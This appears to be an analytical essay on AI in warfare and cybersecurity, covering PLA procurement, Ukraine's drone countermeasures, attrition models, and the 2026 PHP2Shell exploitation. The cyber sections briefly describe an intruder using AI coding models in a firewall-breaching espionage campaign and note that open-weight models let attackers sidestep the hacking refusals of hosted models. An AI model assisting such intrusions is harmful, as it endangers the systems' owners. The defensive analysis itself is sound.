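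China's state arms companies have struggled to develop the necessary technology, so the government encourages civilian companies and universities to work for the PLA. This policy, called military-civil fusion, dates from 2007. Three researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for its effects in 2,857 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024 (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*).

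State-owned companies and research institutes with ties to the defence sector were 11 of the top 15 suppliers in the data. But among suppliers with at least two contracts, companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did. Most of these companies were founded after 2010. The PLA therefore seems to be buying from outside its traditional suppliers, although some of the newer companies probably have undisclosed ties to the state. The data exclude classified work, and most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 with a published value totalled $535.5 million.

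*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the PLA asked for rather than what it bought. The researchers collected more than 9,000 public requests for proposals from the same two years and read many of those about command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted software to predict political unrest, detect American ships and submarines, make deepfakes, and help commanders choose targets. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

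Many requests gave the supplier only three to six months to complete a small project, often a prototype. That period cannot be used in the formula as China's adoption time, because adoption also includes training and reorganising units. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies. The PLA made exceptions, since it asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

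Probasco and colleagues conclude that America's lead in AI models does not guarantee that its military will deploy AI better than China's. They could not establish which of the PLA's requests led to working systems, so the requests are weak evidence of what the PLA can do, though they are good evidence of what it wants.

Civilian industry gives China a clearer advantage in drones. Steckler reports that Chinese companies make more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones and about 90 percent of those sold in the United States. If Ding and Dafoe are right that armed forces depend on their country's industry, this advantage could matter more to the PLA than being a few months behind in language models.

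### The Chinese military's own doubts

Chinese officers and military researchers write openly about some of their difficulties. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with ties to the PLA. Many were about speeding up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

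One difficulty is a shortage of realistic data. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has little combat experience to train AI on. The journals mention gaps in data on underwater conditions and complex air combat. They propose collecting more data, generating artificial data, and designing models that need fewer examples. Artificial data can help, but a simulation may leave out what a real enemy would do to confuse the system.

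The PLA also worries about its officers, who it says often struggle to evaluate a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make their own operational decisions, deploy forces and handle the unexpected. It calls these weaknesses the "five incapables". An army with such officers tends to keep decisions at the top. Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason the PLA is so interested in software that recommends decisions.

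AI might help weak officers or help senior commanders control more units directly. But an officer who struggles to evaluate a situation may also struggle to notice when the software is wrong about it. The newspaper PLA Daily compared AI to a violin, because the result depends on the player. Researchers in China have proposed standard AI courses for soldiers and better ways of presenting the software's options. The American captain who put off the AI update was able to act on his doubts. That freedom slows adoption but may prevent mistakes. A more centralised army might install new systems sooner but learn of their faults later.

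Chinese authors raise other risks. An enemy could feed the AI false signals, exploit hidden weaknesses in its code, or attack the power plants and computing centres it depends on. The software might also keep officers in an "information cocoon", where they overlook explanations it has not suggested. Some authors doubt that AI will clear the fog of war and expect it only to change the kind of confusion commanders face.

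So far, there is more evidence that the Chinese military uses AI for logistics than for speeding up kill chains or coordinating drones. Army, navy and air force units have reported using it to manage warehouses, but Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of the other two uses in the military's publications. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones in tests, but this would be much harder while an enemy was jamming them.

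American failures are easier to find because former officers such as Steckler can write about them, while China's official media may leave out embarrassing ones, so it is hard to judge which country adopts AI faster. Wang and colleagues recommend watching the PLA's exercises and new uncrewed systems, which are also among the best places for the PLA to collect the data it lacks.

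## When both sides keep adapting in war, does either stay ahead?

In Ukraine's drone war, neither side seems to have kept a lead. A rival can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, and both armies keep finding ways round each other's defences. A weaker country can also do a lot of damage without taking the lead. In 2026 Iran could not stop American forces from bombing it, but it used cheap drones and missiles against them.

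### Five moves in Ukraine's drone war

Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones a year. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using live video from the drone's camera. The dates in the table show when each device was in use, not when it first appeared.

| Move | What it is meant to defeat | In use by |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled attack drones | Troops and vehicles | 2022 |
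| Jamming the radio link | Radio-controlled drones | 2024 |
| Fibre-optic control | Jamming | 2025 |
| AI guidance in the last stretch of flight | Jamming | 2024 |
| Interceptor drones | Attack drones | 2026 |

Ukrainian forces were already flying small FPV drones in 2022, which soldiers could arm with improvised explosives. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) points out that a remotely piloted drone is useless without its communications link, so each side tried to jam the other's. Some drones now switch frequencies automatically when jammed. Jamming helped make most FPV drones miss, but it did not drive them from the battlefield.

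A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera's picture back. There is no radio signal to jam, and hills and buildings do not break the link. These drones therefore solve much of the same problem as AI guidance, with far simpler technology. Steckler reported in August 2026 that their number in Ukraine was growing.

The pilot flies an AI-guided drone close to a target and selects it on the screen. Software then tracks the target through the camera and steers the drone over roughly the last 100 to 1,000 metres, even if jamming cuts the link (Euromaidan Press, *We try anything that can kill more Russians*). According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Russia and Ukraine had increasingly worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent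 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. Steckler found that many FPV drones had some AI by August 2026, but every uncrewed system still needed at least one pilot.

Interceptor drones are a far cheaper defence than missiles against the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds by the tens of thousands. Steckler reports that companies run by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, make interceptors and attack drones that have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine.

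### How long does one round take?

Whether either side stays ahead depends on what has to change. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones, at about $500 per station, to recognise aircraft by their sound. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the software, and then they update every station remotely. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which describes Zvook, also estimates that adversaries can copy hardware designs within weeks. Supplying a whole army can take much longer. Ukraine and Russia were both working on machine vision by mid-2023, but AI-enhanced drones were still a tiny share of Ukraine's production in 2024.

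CSIS expects AI software to give Ukraine a more lasting lead, because encryption makes the programs hard to copy. But it also reports that Ukrainian engineers build on open-source computer vision models, which Russian engineers can download too. Steckler notes that drones on both sides have carried Nvidia's Jetson computers, which Russia gets through unofficial dealers. So encryption may protect one company's program without stopping Russia from writing its own equivalent.

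### How much AI guidance helps

CSIS estimates that AI raises a drone's success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which would reduce the average number of drones needed per success from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half. This fits CSIS's interviews, according to which Ukrainian units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The saving can exceed the cost of the software. Suppose a drone costs $500 and the guidance module adds $300. The plain drone costs about $3,300 per success at a success rate of 15 percent, while the guided one costs about $1,070 at 75 percent. Soldiers can also learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, so a unit depends less on a few skilled pilots.

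However, the estimate rests on interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, rather than on a controlled trial. "Success" is also a loose term here, because Ukrainian forces expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point. A drone that lands beside a tank may do it little harm. The figures date from March 2025, when such drones were still rare and Russia had little reason to develop countermeasures.

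### Iran's attacks on a stronger opponent

Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region during the 39 days of fighting between 28 February and 8 April 2026, according to Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven service members. One of the aircraft was an E-3, a flying radar station worth $300 million. The United States has only 15 left, and their replacement is years away.

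A Shahed costs about $35,000, though Scharre (2026) cites some recent estimates of $7,000. If all 4,400 drones were Shaheds, they cost between $31 million and $154 million in total, at most about half the price of the E-3. A missile attack, not a drone, destroyed the E-3. The table compares the price of one drone with the price of one shot at it.

| Interceptor | Price | Compared with a $35,000 drone | Compared with a $7,000 drone |
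|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 times as much | 571 times as much |
| Coyote | About $125,000 | 3.6 times as much | 18 times as much |
| Merops | About $15,000 | Less than half as much | About twice as much |

These ratios leave out the value of what the interceptor protects. A $4 million missile that saves a $300 million aircraft is money well spent, and the United States is far richer than Iran. The more serious problem for the United States was that it could not replace the missiles quickly. It used roughly half of its Patriots and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD missiles, which intercept ballistic missiles. Scharre expects rebuilding the stocks to take years, during which American forces in Asia and Europe will also be more vulnerable.

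Horowitz describes a similar exchange in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War*. For almost two years, the Houthis in Yemen launched drones costing $20,000 to $50,000 at American warships in the Red Sea, and the US Navy shot them down with $2 million missiles. He thinks a wealthy country can afford this against a militia but could not keep it up in a war with China or Russia.

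In June 2026, Iran's government was still in power and controlled the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its objectives. The drones may not have decided this outcome, because Iran lies beside the strait and could have threatened shipping with mines or older missiles, and bombing alone has often failed to make governments give in. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) treats the war as another failure of strategic air power, this time assisted by AI. Iran's attacks do show that a country can lose control of its own airspace and still make the war expensive for the side that controls it.

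### When numbers beat quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for a battle in which two forces keep shooting at each other. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, a the rate at which one A unit destroys B units, and b the rate at which one B unit destroys A units. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

So aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle, and side A wins if aA² is greater than bB². This is Lanchester's square law. Numbers count for more than effectiveness because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units. A force outnumbered three to one needs 3² = 9 times the effectiveness per unit to draw.

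Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) of the RAND Corporation apply this law in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They estimate that Germany's Me 262 jet of the Second World War was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, so three times as many Mustangs could have matched it. They doubt that any side can do much better than nine to one against a capable opponent.

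ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* illustrates the study with a battle between 300 autonomous fighters and 950 simpler drones, each a ninth as effective. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The study estimates that a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. In the past, a side that used greater numbers to make up for lower quality usually had to spend more overall, but with AI it might spend less.

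The square law assumes that every unit can see and shoot at any enemy unit, moves on to a new target as soon as it destroys one, and never runs out of ammunition. It also assumes that neither side retreats or receives reinforcements. Real battles rarely meet these conditions.

If soldiers fire blindly into an area, a larger force gives the enemy more to hit, which cancels part of its advantage. Numbers also matter less if units can fight only one at a time, as swordsmen do in a narrow pass. In both cases, side A wins if aA is greater than bB, and a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness. Under this linear law, the 300 fighters would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 of their own. The case for using many cheap units depends heavily on whether most of them can get within range and shoot.

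In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) argues that drones behave more like missiles than like guns, because they arrive in salvos and the other side can shoot them down. The US Navy captain Wayne Hughes developed a different model for such weapons. For example, suppose a fleet has ten ships, each ship can stop three missiles, and two hits sink a ship. A salvo of 30 missiles does no damage. If the salvo is 40, ten missiles get through and can sink five ships, and a salvo of 50 can sink the whole fleet.

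In Hughes's model, a weaker force can win if it strikes first with more missiles than the defences can handle. Hughes had set out to show that navies should concentrate their strength in fewer, more capable ships, but he concluded the opposite from his equations. The model also shows that a small shortfall in defence can let through a large part of an attack, which is why shrinking stocks of interceptors are so dangerous.

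Davis thinks both models apply on land, but at different moments. Troops who gather within range of enemy drones are easy targets, so they have to stay dispersed until they have suppressed the drones. They then have to concentrate quickly to take an objective, when greater numbers are again an advantage under Lanchester's law, and disperse again afterwards. For the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile, an army can buy more than 130 FPV drones, which would score at least 13 hits even if only one in ten succeeded.

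### Hiding and command

The RAND study also examines whether AI will help the side that searches or the side that hides. Many people expect AI to make the battlefield transparent by combining pictures, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. The study proposes that armies also build "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time movements for gaps in satellite coverage. A 2019 War on the Rocks article, co-written by one of the study's authors, argued that AI might help hiders at least as much as finders.

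The study points out that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. However, computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, which weakens this argument. The study's stronger point is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

Evidence from the field is mixed. Steckler recounts how US Marines evaded an AI camera by hiding under cardboard boxes or disguising themselves as trees, and Russian and Ukrainian forces use plywood decoy weapons and heat-masking cloaks. CSIS reports that AI can see through some camouflage that deceives people, but that developers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes its methods. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how China's army trains troops to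 change how vehicles appear to cameras and radar, and to feed false data to an opponent's AI.

The study predicts less change in command. It predicts that armies will keep mission command, in which senior officers set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them, even though AI might seem to favour either a single headquarters that directs everything or swarms that decide for themselves. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not, however clever the software is at either end. Jamming strengthens this argument, because a unit that has lost contact has to decide for itself. If the prediction is right, the Chinese army's habit of keeping decisions at the top could become a greater handicap.

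### Has the United States lost its lead?

Scharre concludes that the United States has lost its lead in drones and AI and cannot expect to win it back. Any country can build cheap drones, and the United States is unusually bad at building anything cheaply. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. The Pentagon has committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each. Scharre expects China's military to have AI models as good as today's American ones within a few months, before American forces can reorganise around theirs.

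Scharre does not think such parity is unusual in war. He cites the scholar Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars from 1956 to 1992 the opponents' technology was on average less than three years apart. Scharre infers that how an army uses its weapons usually matters more than how new they are.

Scharre still sees value in a short lead. He wants tighter export controls and action against distillation, which he hopes could extend a three-month lead in AI to 18 months. He also counts on America's advantage in computing power, so his claim of parity applies better to AI models than to AI power as a whole.

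Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI, doubts that Ukraine is a good guide to other wars. He wrote in Foreign Affairs that small, cheap drones have proved highly effective there because of unusual conditions. Neither side has air superiority, and since mid-2023 neither has been able to manoeuvre tanks, infantry and artillery together on a large scale. Instead, small groups of infantry cross minefields to probe fixed lines, within easy reach of short-range drones. An air force that controlled the sky could bomb the drone crews and their supplies, and a fast-moving army might not stay within their range for long.

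The war with Iran tests only part of this. The United States dominated the sky, but Iran kept launching long-range drones at large, fixed bases, whereas Bronk was writing about short-range quadcopters at the front. He may be right that an army with air superiority would suffer much less from FPV drones, even if Scharre is right that it cannot keep its bases safe.

Scharre's conclusion also covers only drones and AI. He calls the American military the most powerful in the world, and Horowitz thinks it is still far ahead of China in undersea warfare. Small drones are cheap and use commercial technology, so losing a lead in them is weak evidence of how long leads in expensive, purely military technology will last.

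### Do the lessons reach countries outside the war?

Other countries learn from these wars, and designs spread more easily than some other lessons. Russia took the Shahed design from Iran, and the United States later copied it for its LUCAS drone. Companies also carry equipment and experience out of the war. The German firm Quantum Systems has supplied more than 500 reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, where it changed how they navigate to cope with GPS jamming. Merops, an American interceptor, appeared at a NATO demonstration in Poland in November 2025.

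Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI and could speed up an arms race between the great powers. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge. These exchanges could partly make up for China's lack of combat data.

Armed groups learn too. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. In 2025 Ukraine was investigating reports that people linked to cartels had joined its International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. The rise came before those reports, so training in Ukraine cannot explain it. Kempkey and colleagues also note that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread this way so far.

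Practical knowledge goes out of date quickly. A visiting officer can learn which frequencies Russian jammers cover, but pilots and jammers may both have changed frequencies by the time the officer's army has bought new radios. Labelled combat footage stays useful for longer, though it shows Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields and would help less in a war at sea. Outsiders also have to judge which lessons depend on the conditions Bronk describes.

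### A device or the ability to adapt

Rivals can copy or counter a device quickly, so the ability to produce the next one may matter more than any single device. Ukraine approved 140 drone designs for military use in the first nine months of 2024, about one every two days. Its companies sell guidance, cameras and other components as separate modules that fit many kinds of drone, so a unit can replace a part that no longer works against the enemy and keep the rest.

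Horowitz's theory of adoption stresses flexibility, which he illustrates with historical examples. The Germans who defeated France in 1870 had worked out how to fight with the railway and the telegraph, though they had invented neither. Britain invented the aircraft carrier and then fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

This ability does not last by itself either. It seems to depend on how much danger an army thinks it is in. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan took years to get enough vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. After Defense Secretary Robert Gates made these vehicles a priority in 2007, they fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half. Scharre hopes to create that urgency in peacetime, but his account of the navy's resistance to steamships and the army's doubts about tanks suggests how hard that would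 be.

Adapting quickly has helped Ukraine hold off a larger army, but Russia has adapted too, and Bronk describes advances by either side as slow and made with heavy losses. Davis calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Russia and Ukraine have stayed roughly level with each other, but either could be well ahead of a country that has never had to adapt to fighting under drones like theirs.

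## Does AI help those who defend computer systems more than those who attack them?

The same AI can find software flaws for owners to fix or for attackers to exploit. Drone makers in Ukraine need weeks to copy a rival's design, but attackers can start using a software flaw within hours of learning about it. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI helps owners more where they can install fixes quickly, and attackers more where old or neglected systems stay in use.

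### From discovery to attack

A friendly researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers and agrees with them on a date for disclosure, when the flaw will be made public. The maintainers confirm the flaw, then write and publish a fix, called a patch, which the owner of each affected machine has to install. An attacker who learns of the flaw can exploit it on any affected machine until that machine's owner installs the patch.

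Three serious flaws from 2026 show how much the timing varies.

| Software | Patch published | First reported attacks |
|---|---|---|
| cPanel, for managing web servers | 28 April | 23 February, 64 days earlier |
| WordPress, for building websites | 17 July | About 90 minutes later |
| PHP, a programming language for websites | 21 October | 17 October, four days earlier |

In the cPanel case, defenders lost most of their time before they knew of the flaw. A hosting company had seen attempted attacks in February, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero-day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). The later steps went quickly. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) states that the company published patches about 28 hours after confirming a report, and that over 98 percent of servers now run an updated version. The number of internet addresses where attackers had probably broken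 in fell from 44,000 on 30 April to about 2,000 on 4 May, according to webhosting.today's *CVE-2026-41940 live* (2026). But a patch does not necessarily remove an intruder who is already inside.

*Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026) describes attacks on WordPress that began after a patch was released but before most administrators had read the warning. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so publishing one starts a race between attackers and the owners who have yet to install it.

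AI speeds up finding flaws more than it speeds up the work that people must do afterwards. In PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), an engineer at the nonprofit that supports PHP describes scanning other people's projects with automated tools. The engineer created examples that reproduced each fault, and the maintainers decided whether it was a security problem, an ordinary bug or a false alarm. Many maintainers are volunteers. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests that they tell anyone who reports a flaw that they work on the project in their spare time, and promise a first assessment within two weeks only if they can manage it. If AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can check them, the backlog of reports will grow.

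### Why either side might gain more

An attacker needs only one success. If a network has 100 machines and an attacker has an independent 2 percent chance of breaking into each, the chance of getting into at least one is 87 percent. A failed attack may also do the attacker little harm, but a faulty patch can stop a hospital or a warship from working, so owners test patches before installing them. The American captain who put off an AI update while fighting the Houthis had a similar worry. Some old equipment no longer gets patches, so its owners can only disconnect or replace it.

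The owner has other advantages. A company that keeps its source code private can search it with AI more thoroughly than an outsider can, and can do so before releasing the program. This advantage is smaller for open-source software such as PHP, because attackers can read the code too. The owner can also remove a flaw permanently. For example, attackers can't use the old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic's model found against any machine with the patch.

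Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its owner and an attacker search it with equally good AI. If each finds a share p of the flaws, independently of the other, the attacker finds about 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the owner missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 |
| 50 percent | 25 |
| 90 percent | 9 |
| 99 percent | 1 |

Better AI therefore helps the attacker at first and the owner later, even though both sides improve equally. This illustrates Garfinkel and Dafoe's point that the balance can shift simply because both sides invest more. But the owner has to find nearly every flaw, since an attacker may need only one of the nine left at 90 percent. The example also assumes that the owner patches flaws immediately and never adds new ones by writing more code. On the other hand, two sides using similar models would probably find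 many of the same flaws, which would help the owner.

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in software used by both its own country and a rival can report the flaw or keep it secret. Reporting it protects the agency's own country but gives up a way into the rival's systems, while keeping it secret leaves both countries exposed. As AI improves, the rival becomes more likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret becomes riskier.

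### A model of the contest

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, describes this rivalry with a mathematical model in which an attacker and a defender each choose how much AI to use. In terms of odds, the model is

odds of a breach = starting odds × h(a) / (1 + δ(a) × d × s)

where a is the attacker's use of AI and d is the defender's. The factor h(a) shows how much AI strengthens the attack. The defender can process a range s of signals, such as logs and alerts. The factor δ(a) shows how well each unit of defensive AI works, and it falls as the attacker adapts. For example, if a defender's AI becomes good at detecting intruders, the attacker uses AI to get better at hiding. Bono calls the share of effectiveness that the defender loses in this way the adversarial discount.

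The model's main measure is the "arms race ratio", R. It divides the rise in the chance of a breach from one more unit of attacking AI by the fall from one more unit of defensive AI. Below 1, the defender's next unit has more effect, and above 1, the attacker's does. Before either side has started using AI, the ratio is

R₀ = αN^ρ / (δ₀ × s × (1 + γ(N − 1)))

| Term | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
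| α | How much the first unit of AI strengthens an attack | 0.5 |
| N | Number of separate places to attack, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts | 10 |
| ρ | How thinly more places spread the defender's capacity to process signals, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full proportion) | 1 |
| δ₀ | How well defensive AI works before the attacker adapts | 0.5 |
| s | Range of signals the defender can process | 2 |
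| γ | How much signals from one place help to detect attacks on another, from 0 to 1 | Varies |

The values are invented. With one place to attack, R₀ is 0.5 / (0.5 × 2) = 0.5, so a unit of defensive AI does twice as much as a unit of attacking AI. With ten places and no correlation between their signals (γ = 0), R₀ rises to 5. With ten places and full correlation (γ = 1), R₀ is 0.5, the same as with one place.

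Correlation matters because an odd login on a laptop and an unusual download from a cloud account may look innocent separately but together suggest an intruder. In the example, raising γ from 0 to only 0.1 cuts R₀ from 5 to about 2.6, and once γ passes about 0.44, the defender's next unit has more effect than the attacker's.

The ratio changes once the two sides invest. The full formula for a single place is

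R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)ds) / (h(a)δ(a)s) + |δ′(a)|d / δ(a)

where h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change as the attacker uses more AI. The second term is the attacker's extra gain from wearing down defences that are already in place. Suppose the defender in the one-place example uses one unit of AI, the attacker has not started, and attacking AI would initially wear down the defence at a rate of 20 percent per unit. R is then 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the attacker's next unit would now have more effect. The defender is still safer than before, because the odds of a breach have halved. If the chance was 20 percent at the start, it is now about 11 percent.

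In this model, under certain conditions, a head start gives no lasting lead because the contest settles at the same point whichever side starts first. A defender who starts late suffers more breaches along the way but ends up no less secure.

Because a and d measure how intensively each side uses AI, the ratio does not show which side must spend more. Bono uses no measured values, assumes that all the places are alike, and leaves out the cost of correlating signals. The model also omits how an attack spreads from a compromised supplier to its customers. It does not distinguish a detection system that attackers can learn to evade from a patch that permanently removes a flaw, so it may understate the prospects of defenders who can patch quickly.

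Bono also argues, without deriving it formally, that organisations spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing signals. Better private defences partly divert attackers to other targets, whereas shared signals help everyone detect a campaign. Armed forces may find sharing especially hard because they classify so much of what they know. Correlation also deters states less than it deters criminals. A criminal may give up on a well-defended network, but a state that badly wants what is inside will probably switch to a simpler attack that leaves fewer traces.

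### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody knew how to exploit them. Maintainers with little time have to fix the most dangerous bugs first, and these had seemed harmless. Early coverage treated the decision as a scandal, and *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) stressed that a small team had known of the problem before the public did.

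In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, working with AI, turned the two bugs, nicknamed PHP2Shell, into working attacks. The bugs could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. The team reported them to the PHP Foundation, which spent months arranging for the largest web hosts to get patches before the public release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | First attempted attacks |
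| 21 October | PHP publishes emergency patches, and mass attempts begin soon afterwards |
| 23–24 October | Intruders break into most of the firewalls later found by the security company Dream |
| 24 October | Attackers succeed in running commands on a researcher's decoy servers |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirms attacks and gives federal agencies until 29 October to patch |
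| 23 November | SecurityWeek reports a new flaw that reopens the same route |

Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that technical details leaked before the patches came out. Whittaker thinks the details mostly stayed secret, but adds that Amazon saw some attacks before the release, so a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came four days before the patches, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

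The feared wave of break-ins did not follow. More than 22.6 million installations were potentially vulnerable, but by 30 October no WordPress site was known to have been compromised (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, 2026). The security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks, and Dream had found 24 compromised firewalls (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026). Palo Alto Networks also confirmed attacks on its firewalls where owners had left the management page open to the internet (The Hacker News, *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces*, 2026).

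These counts include only attacks that someone noticed. The decoy servers are also weak evidence of how well the attack works elsewhere, because their setup made the attack easier, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*.

Dream found that a capable attacker used the few days after the release to locate about 19,000 firewalls on the internet and narrow them to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. On 22 of the 24 firewalls that Dream found compromised, the attacker only left a way to get back in. The other two seemed to belong to an organisation linked to the US government, and the attacker concentrated on them. Dream thinks the attacker probably still has access to that organisation's internal network.

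The intruder had used Anthropic's Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese actor, citing Chinese-language text, hacking tools associated with Chinese groups, and the use of Chinese models. The use of these models is weak evidence, since people worldwide use them.

Giving large hosts the patches early probably prevented many break-ins. Defenders were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit and that attackers generally had to adapt the attack to each kind of target. AI may soon make that work take much less effort. The case also suggests that AI can make old bugs dangerous even if maintainers had good reason to ignore them before, so maintainers may need to recheck years of reports.

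The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites during the emergency. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because there would be few victims whether the threat was overstated or the defence worked. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) shows that patching once was not enough.

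Smaller organisations may have had more trouble. How quickly an organisation can respond may depend heavily on its size (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). Many organisations also have to wait for a supplier to update a product that contains PHP, such as a firewall.

### How long does early access to a model help?

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave selected defenders access about two months before the public got a model of similar general ability. The public model blocks many hacking requests, so its release did not necessarily give attackers the same hacking ability.

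An open-weight model gives attackers more freedom because they can run it on their own computers. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave them roughly the hacking ability of Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, defenders' head start over people using open-weight models lasted about six months at most. States with secret models may have caught up sooner.

Two to six months is long enough to patch a product like cPanel, whose maker needed about a day to write the fix, but short for software like PHP, where preparing the release alone took months. PHP's flaws were still open to attack more than six months after Anthropic's programme began. Early access to a model also helps less if the maintainers who must check its findings get no more staff or money. Whittaker reports that bug reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the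 same.

A few months' head start with a new AI model can be worth more to defenders than to attackers. A flaw that the owner patches in those months stays patched after everyone else has the model. An attacker with the same head start collects secret flaws, but these lose their value as owners find and fix them. Intruders who have already broken in, however, may stay hidden for much longer.

### Could AI make cyberattacks decisive in war?

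Attackers have almost always used cyber weapons for narrow, tactical purposes, although governments have long described these weapons as strategic, meaning that they could change the course of a conflict. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this is because attackers have struggled to predict what an attack will do, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to gather enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to make broad, lasting attacks more feasible, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

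The campaign that Dream found was still tactical by this standard. The intruder had AI tools and thousands of possible targets but concentrated on a couple of government-linked servers, apparently to spy. More agents would allow more such break-ins at once, but they would not necessarily help a general predict whether an attack on a power grid would cut electricity for long enough to aid an invasion.

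Defenders are short of experts too, and AI may also relieve their shortage. Bono notes that Chad Heitzenrater argued in 2025 that AI may reduce the attacker's advantage under the right conditions. The RAND study of drones and mass, which Heitzenrater also worked on, treats cyber offence against cyber defence as one of its four competitions. Burdette, who worked on the study too, and his colleagues recommend that the US military use AI in ways that take advantage of cyber resilience, the ability to keep working during an attack and recover afterwards.

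Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, argue that perfect security is neither achievable nor affordable, so organisations should design systems that keep their most important functions going while under attack. AI agents could watch for intruders, cut off infected machines, restore services, and refer doubtful cases to people. For example, if an agent finds an intruder on one computer, disconnecting the computer limits the damage but reveals that the defender has noticed. Letting the intruder continue in a sealed-off part of the network may reveal what they want, but they might escape. A military in battle might also need that computer to stay online.

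## Are rivals forced to race, or can they agree to limits?

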